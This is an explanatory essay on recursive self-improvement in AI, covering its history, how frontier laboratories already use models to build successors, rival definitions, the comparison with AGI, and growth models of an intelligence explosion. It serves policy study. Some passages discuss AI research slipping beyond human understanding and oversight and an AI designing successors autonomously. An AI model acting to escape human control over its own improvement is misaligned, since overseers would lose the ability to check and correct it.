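# Is recursive self-improvement a coherent threshold, and can regulation rest on it?

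## What is recursive self-improvement, and why is it now a policy question?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI development, and the better AI that results does the same. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, and for decades it interested mainly philosophers, futurists and a few computer scientists. AI companies now do this every day, at least loosely, by using their best models to help build the next ones. Researchers disagree about how far this can go. Some expect a steady gain in productivity, while others expect an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid growth in AI capability that the process itself drives. An explosion is only one possible result of RSI, which could also proceed slowly or gradually stop.

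The fast version of RSI would leave people little time to react, so companies and lawmakers have started to consider RSI as a trigger, a condition that brings a duty or restriction into force. Whether RSI can serve as a trigger depends on what happens inside an AI laboratory.

### How a frontier model is made

Frontier models are among the most capable models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from early June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work of AI development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). In the broad sense, "AI research" covers both. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026)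 draw a similar line between the tasks of research scientists and research engineers, and concede that nobody yet has a detailed, widely accepted account of the work. Their report came out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

The cycle begins with an idea, such as a new arrangement of the network or a different mix of training data. A researcher has to judge whether the idea is worth testing, because no developer has enough compute, the processing power of specialised chips, to try everything. Engineers write the code, and the team usually tries the idea on a small model before a large one. AI does more of the coding than of any other step. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks each proposed change for defects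 before it is merged. When Anthropic ran that reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

AI also runs experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were copies of the model that could run programs and share findings. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer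 cleanly to models of production size.

Choosing what to work on remains largely a human job. Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Because the 64% comes only from moments when the researcher had made a mistake, it is better evidence that a model gives useful second opinions than that it has better research judgement.

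The next step is data and training. Developers collect and filter text and code, and for the later stages of training they build reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that score a model's attempts so that training can reinforce the successful ones. Language models now do much of the filtering and grading. One company employee told the CSET workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand training environments, far more than one person could have built by hand. Engineers also watch for failures during training runs, and they now hand some of this work to models. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to investigate. In about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting, which would normally take two or three days.

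The developer then evaluates the new model, partly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and the model passes if its fix passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to saturation, or close to full marks, in two years. A saturated benchmark can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Even a new benchmark measures only what a model can do, not how much it speeds up the people who build its successor, so Favaro and Clark turn to evidence from inside the company.

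Public deployment comes last, but Toner and colleagues report that researchers often start using a new model before its release. A model that codes better or runs experiments faster then helps the same staff with the next round of ideas, code and tests, which starts the loop again. Each round produces a separate successor, so the model in use does not rewrite itself.

When AI speeds up one part of AI development, the whole process speeds up by less. If coding takes half of a project's time, instant coding makes the project at most twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic ran into it when the volume of new code made human review a bottleneck. Progress can also happen without AI contributing to its own development, as when a developer buys more chips. Algorithmic progress means finding better methods, which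 get more capability from the same compute or the same capability from less. An AI system that finds such methods contributes to its successor even if the developer buys no more chips.

### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, began from a machine much further along than a coding agent. The 1965 argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
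2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.
4. So an intelligence explosion would follow, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) gives the argument for the third step. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design. This includes the machine itself, since people designed it, so it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the new machine, and to each one after it.

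This argument assumes, as Chalmers openly states, that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between systems. It also assumes that machines able to build successors will do so. Chalmers allows for "defeaters", including disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A regulation that halted the process would be active prevention, so the argument, even if it is sound, does not imply that regulation is futile.

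Good's argument is weak on size and speed, because its premises make each machine better than the last without specifying how much better. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and is then run on its own code. The first pass might gain 20%, the second 3%, and after a few more the gains fall to zero, so the program improves repeatedly without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a similar point about research in general, where good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry's research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and it kept up Moore's law, the regular doubling of hardware capacity, only by adding large amounts of labour and capital.

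Good had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term RSI and takes the explosion seriously, treated the matter as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how large the returns are when a system uses its gains to improve itself further. Good's premises cannot settle that quantitative question. Good also wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

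Control was part of the idea from the start. Good called the machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) includes that condition, but Chalmers and Yudkowsky both end their quotations just before it.

### From one program to a whole laboratory

Good's argument applies only once an ultraintelligent machine exists. Yudkowsky thought that self-improvement could begin in a less intelligent system. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his default scenario was a single "seed" AI that people design to improve itself and that goes on to become superintelligent. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

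Yudkowsky expected that a weak AI would at first improve only small parts of itself, and only against clear performance measures that its programmers supplied. Anthropic's practice in 2026 looks much like this. It gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes fixed correctness checks. Unlike the AI Yudkowsky described, though, Claude is speeding up the training of a different model and doesn't change its own network.

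Self-rewriting programs of the kind Yudkowsky imagined were still "purely theoretical" in 2015, according to Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy set a demanding standard for RSI, requiring a system to improve its own ability to improve. Inventing a faster kind of memory would meet that standard, but buying more memory would not. Human scientists were already building better AI with the help of steadily improving software, which Yampolskiy classed as "indirect" RSI but hesitated to call self-improvement because the scientists themselves did not change.

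Recursive self-improvement has so far developed indirectly. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. The whole laboratory improves, including its staff, models, chips and accumulated code, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reasonably asks what the "self" is. A regulator could at least look for the moment when a program starts to rewrite itself. Finding such a moment is harder in a laboratory that hands over its work task by task, where people keep checking some of the work long after they have stopped doing it themselves.

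### How the term reached politics

In 2025 AI insiders were increasingly preoccupied with automating AI research, but the subject barely figured in policy discussion, according to CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026). OpenAI had already announced that it wanted a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and in September 2026 it announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks. The same month Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the faster an "RSI takeoff" looked likely to be, the more the company could benefit from staying private for a while before listing on the stock market, according to a report from The Information quoted by R&D World.

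Investors have since funded startups working on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Recursive Superintelligence, led by Richard Socher, raised $650 million and put about two-thirds of it into a single contract for compute (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). Mirendil, founded by two former Anthropic researchers, raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gave an incomplete count of more than $3 billion invested in RSI startups in half a year. It also described related work at Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance, and noted that no company had yet closed the self-improvement loop.

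Toner and colleagues made the case for government interest in a workshop report published in January. As AI does more of the research, people understand and oversee less of it. If the research also speeds up, executives, officials and the public have less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. Much of this could happen without outsiders seeing it, because companies use their new models internally first. Workshop participants disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and worth preparing for. They also doubted that new data would settle the disagreement, because each side starts from different assumptions about how AI research works.

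By September 2026 several AI executives had joined a public call to slow AI development. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* included a more modest proposal, that each company publicly disclose its progress toward automating its own research. Critics whom Scribner cites thought the alarm was overdone and saw little more than the automation of coding. Anthropic said it would expect to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

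RSI is an obvious candidate for the trigger, but the companies do not talk about it as one thing. Anthropic wrote in June that "we are not there yet". At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind credited progress in recursive self-improvement for the laboratory's latest gains and faster releases, according to Faridi (2026) in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*. Both statements can be true if the companies mean different things by the term, but a rule would need a single meaning. Does the term describe a real, observable change in how AI develops? If so, can a rule depend on it?

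## How many different things does the term name, and is it as ill-defined as AGI?

The economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham sorted the competing definitions of RSI in a July 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. All the definitions they read involve feedback, in which more capable models speed up the work of improving models. They differ on how strong the feedback has to be and whether humans can still take part.

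### Three families of definition

On the loosest definition, any such feedback counts. Whitfill and Cunningham attribute this usage to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the online forum LessWrong. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) also uses it, explaining RSI on his blog as "when AI systems help train their successors". Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) followed it in saying that RSI "may already be underway". A few lines later, it placed "true self-improving systems" in the near future, which only makes sense on a stricter definition.

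One stricter meaning requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Whitfill and Cunningham attribute this meaning to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, Lambert sets three conditions for RSI: models must keep producing better models, each new model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert doesn't expect AI development to meet them, arguing that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert also argues that each additional agent will contribute less, partly because similar models find similar solutions, and that people inside companies will keep competing for compute. Lambert calls the likely result "lossy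 self-improvement", in which models become central to AI development but progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

Even these conditions are somewhat ambiguous. Suppose capability starts at 100 and rises by 10% in each round, with all rounds equally long. The gains are 10 points, then 11, then 12.1, so each improvement is bigger than the last, although this is ordinary exponential growth. Growth is faster than exponential only if the percentage rises. Whitfill and Cunningham read Lambert as meaning faster-than-exponential growth, but Lambert's wording fits either kind.

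Other definitions specify who does the work and set no speed. In the June essay from Anthropic, Favaro and Clark reserve the term for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Helen Toner of CSET told a TechCrunch reporter for *RSI is the new AGI* (May 2026) that on the classic definition "there are no humans needed". She said a company using AI for as much of its research as it can does not qualify. Richard Socher of Recursive Superintelligence told the same reporter that the startup wants to automate the whole process of thinking up, carrying out and validating research ideas.

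Rapid progress and full autonomy can each occur without the other. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes asking an AI product, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could. After one prompt, the AI trained a small model from scratch, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it made and tested several. No human helped, but the new model was far weaker than the one that built it and could not have continued the work. Conversely, in one of Anthropic's scenarios, people still set research directions and judge results while the efficiency gains compound. In its fully autonomous scenario, the pace depends on available compute and how quickly the AI finds more efficient methods. If compute were scarce and the AI found such methods slowly, progress could be slow even with AI running the entire laboratory.

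### Why two economists gave up the term

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), published a month before the METR note, collects the exact wording of definitions from 28 publications, from Good's 1965 paper to a June 2026 issue of Jack Clark's newsletter. Most of the terms appear only in the publication that coined them. Five of the 28 entries define the term "recursive self-improvement", and the others define related terms such as "singularity", "explosive growth" or "software intelligence explosion".

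The five do not agree. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described RSI as a process that "might continue long enough" to cause an intelligence explosion. In 2026 Davidson, Halperin and two co-authors wrote of a feedback loop "leading to" one, which comes close to making the explosion part of the idea. Clark appears twice, for the Anthropic essay and for the newsletter, which distinguishes two kinds of RSI. In the "maximalist" version an AI system autonomously designs its own successor, while in the "prosaic" version the productivity of AI laboratories starts to show a compounding speedup. Anthropic's "we are not there yet" refers to the maximalist version. What the essay reports about the company is much closer to the prosaic one.

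Several related terms have numerical definitions. The economist William Nordhaus defined a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. Davidson used "explosive growth" for growth in world output above 30% a year. Davidson and Houlden described an AI able to replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. These definitions are precise, but they measure different things, so they have not brought the field closer to a common meaning. For example, an AI that met the last definition might take years to affect world output at all.

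Whitfill and Cunningham responded by giving up RSI as a technical term. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they wrote with seven other economists, keeps the phrase in its title but analyzes how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without ever-faster growth in outside inputs. This loses very little for forecasters, who want to know how capable AI will be and when. But it leaves out autonomy, which matters to anyone worried about human oversight. A laboratory could hand over all its research to AI without progress speeding up, and a measure of feedback strength would not reflect this.

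### What improves, and who checks it

Technical researchers have a similar problem with a different vocabulary. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that common terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" lumped together very different ambitions. A model that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake has little in common with an agent that rewrites its own code. The survey therefore sorts methods along two axes.

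One way to sort the papers is by what the system improves. In 393 papers, it improves its behaviour while in use, for instance by criticising and redrafting an answer. In 340, it produces data or rewards that later change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Another 318 are about improving the evaluator, the test, judge or proof checker that decides what counts as better. In 139, the system itself does AI research. The remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

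The other axis is loop closure, the extent to which the steps run without human work or judgement. Chen and colleagues define it by who validates an improvement. At the low end, a person reviews every change. In the middle, an automatic signal, such as a test result, guides the improvement while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. At the high end, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review. Almost all of the 1,250 papers fall in the middle.

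The survey uses the two axes to draw its main distinction, between bounded self-refinement and open-ended RSI. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator and eventually converges. Open-ended RSI also changes the standards by which the system judges improvement. None of the three families of definition requires those standards to change. For example, an AI that built its own successor unaided would satisfy Anthropic's definition even if it worked against tests that people had written and it could not change. The survey would still count that as bounded self-refinement.

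A-Evolve-Training, the most autonomous published system the survey found, ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights. Over four rounds and several weeks, with no human in the loop, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its external results did not improve, and the system began to count a high internal score against a candidate. It came close to closing the loop, but people had chosen the objective and the range of changes it could try.

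This classification describes how a system improves better than it shows whether the improvement is recursive. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a system that improves its answers, then its evaluator, then its research methods would fill three cells, and the grid cannot record that one step led to the next. The word "recursive" refers to that link. The survey also relies on published papers, so it covers frontier developers' work only to the extent that they choose to release it.

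### Whose "self"?

Salvaggio's question about what the "self" is has at least three answers. The narrowest is a single program. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) uses this reading in its census of self-improving systems. To count, a system must use evidence of its own performance to modify its own data, weights or harness, which is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. The modified system must then run the next round, and there must be a measured result on a named benchmark. The census lists 45 such systems from papers published between 2022 and August 2026, and 31 of them improved against a target that a machine could check. A model that helps engineers train a separate successor from scratch would not qualify.

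On a wider reading, the "self" is a family of models or a product. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) reported that OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and said it had helped to engineer itself. A finished model cannot have worked on its own construction, so "itself" has to include earlier versions and perhaps the whole Codex line. Similarly, a lead programmer of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, estimated that it wrote "close to 100%" of the team's code, and TechCrunch concluded that the tool was literally writing itself. But Claude Code is a harness, the software around a model, so rewriting it can make the model more useful without changing the model's weights.

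An AI might not regard its successor as itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) imagines an AI whose goal is to produce as many paper clips as possible. The AI builds a more capable one with a copy of the same goal, but each system gets credit only for the clips it makes, so the successor becomes a stronger competitor for steel. The legal scholar Peter Salib concludes that an AI able to understand this risk would have reason not to improve itself, even by altering its own code. On this account, a successor is part of the same "self" when the two systems' goals succeed or fail together. The argument undercuts the old assumption that a capable AI would seek improvement of its own accord. It has less force for today's laboratories, where the developer decides to build the next model and the current one only has to do the work it is given.

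On the widest reading, the "self" in recursive self-improvement includes the company, with its staff and computers. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure. The process is recursive because the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Anyone who claims that it is autonomous must therefore say how much humans still do, and where. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, assumes the wide reading in *An Alien Mind*. He wants people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop", which would be a contradiction if the "self" were only the machine. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, use the narrow reading, in which AI improves itself without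 people. They recommend "co-improvement" as a safer alternative, in which developers build AI specifically to do research together with humans. OpenAI and these two Meta researchers want something fairly similar, but OpenAI calls it self-improvement and the Meta researchers present it as an alternative to self-improvement.

The company reading can easily become too broad, since a chipmaker that designs new chips on computers running its old ones would also count as recursively self-improving. Sienicki and Sienicki's condition, applied to AI in particular, gives a better test than any theory of identity. Under that test, AI must produce a gain, and that gain must help AI produce the next one. If both hold, it hardly matters whether the two systems are the same "self".

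The boundary still matters for counting inputs. If a developer sells access to its models and spends the money on chips, the extra compute is an outside input to the program but part of the feedback within the company. Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors call this an economic feedback loop and distinguish it from the technological kind. Two people who draw the boundary differently can therefore agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about how much of its progress comes from the loop.

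### One laboratory, several verdicts

The case of Anthropic in mid-2026 makes the differences easier to see. Claude wrote most of the code and could run its own experiments, but people still decided which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to drop an approach. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported a similar pattern. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of their output. More than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

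| Definition of RSI | Has the laboratory reached it? | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI to AI progress | Yes | AI helps to build its successor |
| Compounding speedup of the laboratory (Clark's "prosaic" version) | Probably | Whether productivity gains build on earlier ones |
| Feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth | These facts don't settle it | Whether growth itself keeps speeding up |
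| AI designs its successor fully autonomously | No | People choose the goals and judge the results |
| A program modifies itself and then runs the next round | No | The model works on a separate successor |
| Open-ended RSI, in which the system also changes its own standards | No | People set the standards and audit the outcome |

The verdicts differ although nobody disputes the facts, and more facts of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement. If Claude's share of the code rose from 80% to 99%, all the answers in the table could stay the same, because the share of code does not indicate who sets the goals or whether growth is speeding up.

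Whether AI counts as autonomous also depends on whether the definition concerns what it does or what it could do. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, imagines removing all the humans from a field, and Cunningham quotes the three milestones that follow. At "adequacy", AI could just barely keep producing something alone. At "parity", removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. Cotra wrote that she would not be "totally shocked" to learn that AI research had already passed adequacy, according to TechCrunch. If so, the laboratory in the table already has AI that could continue without people, however slowly, even though people direct all of its work. Doris Xin, the founder of the startup Disarray, makes a bolder claim about what AI could do, saying that with infinite compute and infinite time "we are already there".

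### The case that RSI repeats the trouble with AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. It has been the industry's declared goal for years, and OpenAI and Microsoft wrote it into a contract, but people have never agreed on what would count as AGI. TechCrunch argued in May 2026 that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was taking over the same role and was just as hard to define. A month later The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, used the same headline, *RSI Is the New AGI*. Willison agreed when OpenAI published its September report, which uses the phrases "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI" without defining the term or spelling out the acronym.

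Toner's account of what went wrong with the term AGI is the best basis for this comparison. Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas that looked like a single point from a distance. When all existing AI was narrow, with one system to read postcodes and another to filter spam, "general" was enough to show the direction. But as AI improved, its abilities were so uneven that models met some definitions while falling far short of others. Some serious people declared that AGI had arrived in April 2025, others in December 2025 or February 2026, and others still thought it was a decade or more away. One person might mean an existing model with access to tools, and another an AI that could run civilisation without humans. Toner calls such a word "actively anti-helpful", because the people using it think they are discussing the same thing.

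RSI has followed the same course. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have met every family of definition more or less at once, since it could outdo all human designers, needed none of them and set off an intelligence explosion. While such a machine was remote, nobody had to say which of these features defined RSI. Laboratories have now met the loosest definition but not the strictest, so people have to choose, and most don't say which definition they have chosen. Axios alone gave the term three meanings in about half a year. In January, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (Axios, 2026) applied it to models that keep learning after their training ends. In May, *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) used it for AI that helps speed up AI research. In August, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) described full RSI as the point, not yet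 reached, at which AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors "with minimal human guidance".

News coverage of OpenAI's September report described the company's goal in two different ways. Fortune (2026) described it as AI that designs and builds the next generation "with little human intervention". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* described it as AI that helps to develop more AI. A reader would take the first to be something OpenAI had not yet achieved, but could fairly conclude that the company had been doing the second for years.

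Companies also have reasons to keep the term vague. The psychologist Alison Gopnik called AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, and RSI can serve as one too. In the video for Anthropic's stock market listing, which Willison transcribed, the co-founder Tom Brown told investors that the company's efficiency gains could accelerate further "as we approach recursive self-improvement". An investor can take that as a forecast of faster growth and a regulator can take it as a warning, but neither learns what event would show that Anthropic had reached it. The company may also be sincere. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw both marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in its June essay, as The Batch reported.

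### Ambiguity and vagueness

RSI is ill-defined in two ways. It is ambiguous because it has several meanings: people use it for any feedback, for strong feedback and for full autonomy. Each of those meanings is also vague, as "tall" is, because it has no exact boundary. For example, "little human intervention" and "minimal human guidance" both describe autonomy, but neither phrase sets a limit on how much humans can be involved.

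Writers can avoid the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend or by using separate names. Clark distinguished "maximalist" and "prosaic" versions, and Whitfill and Cunningham discussed feedback strength. A numerical cutoff would not resolve it. If everyone agreed that "little human intervention" meant people doing less than 5% of the research work, one meaning of RSI would be more precise, but it would still be unclear whether someone else using the term meant autonomy or acceleration.

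A cutoff or a scale can fix vagueness. A cutoff at 5%, for example, gives a clear answer but treats 4.9% and 5.1% as different in kind. A scale avoids this by showing how far the process has gone. Cotra's milestones form a scale, and so do the three degrees of loop closure in the survey by Chen and colleagues. These fixes don't help much until people have chosen what the term means, because human involvement and feedback strength can change at different speeds.

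Conitzer saw both faults hold up a practical discussion. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI, but quickly realised that it first had to define the term. One question was whether RSI included cases where humans still carried out some of the steps, which Conitzer thought already described the present. Another was whether it included cases where AI did everything except supply more hardware or approve each proposed step. These cases look like points on one scale of human involvement, so a cutoff could in principle sort them. Approval is hard to place on that scale, though, because people may keep approving steps they no longer understand when the AI argues that the steps are safe. Whoever draws up the scale would have to decide whether that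 still counts as human control.

Conitzer came to think that the group's deeper disagreement was about what would happen next. Some members had in mind a stronger version of today's AI that mostly stayed within computer networks. Others imagined AI that ran factories and sent out space probes, or AI whose thinking people could no longer follow. The conditions they proposed ranged accordingly, from better cybersecurity to a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with human interests. A better definition of RSI would not have ended the disagreement, because people who agree on what the term means can still disagree about how dangerous it is.

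### A level and a rate

The comparison with AGI fails in one important way, because AGI is a level of ability, while RSI is a process with a rate. To decide whether a system is an AGI, someone has to choose the tasks, their weights and the humans to compare it with. Google DeepMind's definition requires human-level performance at most cognitive tasks, while the researcher François Chollet's requires efficient learning of new skills, and the two share no common unit. If RSI means feedback, the main question is how much a gain in AI capability raises the rate of later gains. The answer is a number, though a hard one to estimate. People who disagree about whether the feedback is strong or weak can still agree on what they are measuring, and can check a year later whether it has gone up.

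RSI also depends on a narrower range of abilities than AGI. An AI that writes poor novels or cannot fold laundry may fall short of AGI, but those weaknesses would not prevent RSI, which requires only the ability to make better AI.

These advantages belong mainly to the definitions based on feedback. Full autonomy is a level of ability, something like AGI for a single occupation, so it brings back the unevenness that split the definitions of AGI. OpenAI uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Its agents do a great deal of the building and very little of the deciding. In an Anthropic survey reported by TechCrunch, five of 18 engineers thought that a Claude model, with a better harness, could soon stand in for a mid-level engineer. The model's reported weaknesses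 included taste, understanding the organisation's priorities and managing a week of loosely defined work. Whether such a system counts as an automated researcher depends on how much weight those tasks get, which is the same dispute people have had about AGI.

A rate does not avoid the problem completely either. To measure how fast AI is improving, someone has to define improvement, and a model can get much better at mathematics while barely improving at choosing research projects. The rate also needs a baseline that separates AI's contribution from the effect of buying more chips. And a process can grow without a clear beginning. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called RSI "a continuum" on which all the companies are making progress, but added that people usually use the term to mean "a next level of acceleration", and that this had not yet come.

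Toner's advice also limits the comparison between RSI and AGI. She recommends that people who use "AGI" to predict a sudden change in how the world works name the specific milestone that would cause it. Her first example is fully automated AI research and development, which is very close to the strictest meaning of RSI. Her objection to AGI is a reason to say which kind of RSI one means, not to abandon the idea.

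A concept can be coherent and still be hard to apply at the edges. Toner points out that love and justice are fuzzy too. A concept is incoherent if its parts contradict each other, or if nobody could ever say whether it applied. RSI has clear cases at both ends. A laboratory where people write all the code and run all the experiments by hand is not engaged in it. A system that designed, trained and tested successive generations without help, with each generation taking less time and bringing a larger improvement than the last, would satisfy all three families of definition. The disputes are about the cases in between, which include every current frontier developer.

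Some vague terms describe a process that has a sharp threshold. No fixed number of cases turns an outbreak of disease into an epidemic, but an outbreak grows by itself if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if the average is below one. Whether AI research has a similar threshold depends on how strongly each gain in capability speeds up the next.

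## Is there a real threshold in the mathematics of self-improvement?

In research, two forces pull against each other. Past discoveries supply tools for making new ones, but they also use up the ideas that were easiest to find. The simplest model of this is one line long:

dy/dt = y^(1−b)

Here y is the level of technology and dy/dt is the speed at which it rises. The number b is positive if progress gets harder, in percentage terms, as the technology advances, and negative if it gets easier. The equation is a stripped-down version of a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and several recent studies of RSI build on that model. Starting from y = 1, three values of b lead to very different places:

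| b | y after 1 unit of time | y after 1.9 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 |
| 0 | 2.72 | 6.7 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 400 |

In the last row, y goes to infinity at 2 units of time, while in the other two it keeps growing. All three rows have feedback, because a higher y always makes y rise faster, but they differ in how the percentage growth rate changes. The rate starts at 100% per unit of time in each row. By the time y reaches 4, it has fallen to 50% with b at 0.5 and doubled to 200% with b at −0.5. With b at zero it stays at 100%, which is ordinary exponential growth. So feedback alone does not imply an explosion, although Good treated it as if it did.

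Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the same point with research papers. In the example, a fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes 1.5 months, each later one is shorter still, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. At the break-even point, each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last but takes the same time, because the workforce has doubled too.

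Progress that eventually fizzles can still be fast for a while. In another of Forethought's examples, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### Adding up the feedback loops

These models leave out most of what happens in an AI laboratory. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes some of it by representing AI progress as a graph, with an arrow from one quantity to another wherever the first affects the second. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the second quantity caused by a 1% change in the first. Where arrows form a loop, the loop's strength is the product of their elasticities.

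Their baseline model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it takes less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency affects its own rate of improvement through two loops. In the direct loop, existing methods make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the other, which the economists call the core feedback loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI models, which help find better algorithms. The total elasticity is the sum of the two loops' effects. If it is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning the percentage growth rate rises even if staff and compute stay the same. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls.

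The dividing line is 1 because "pace" here means the absolute amount of improvement per month. If efficiency and pace both rise by 1%, the percentage growth rate stays the same.

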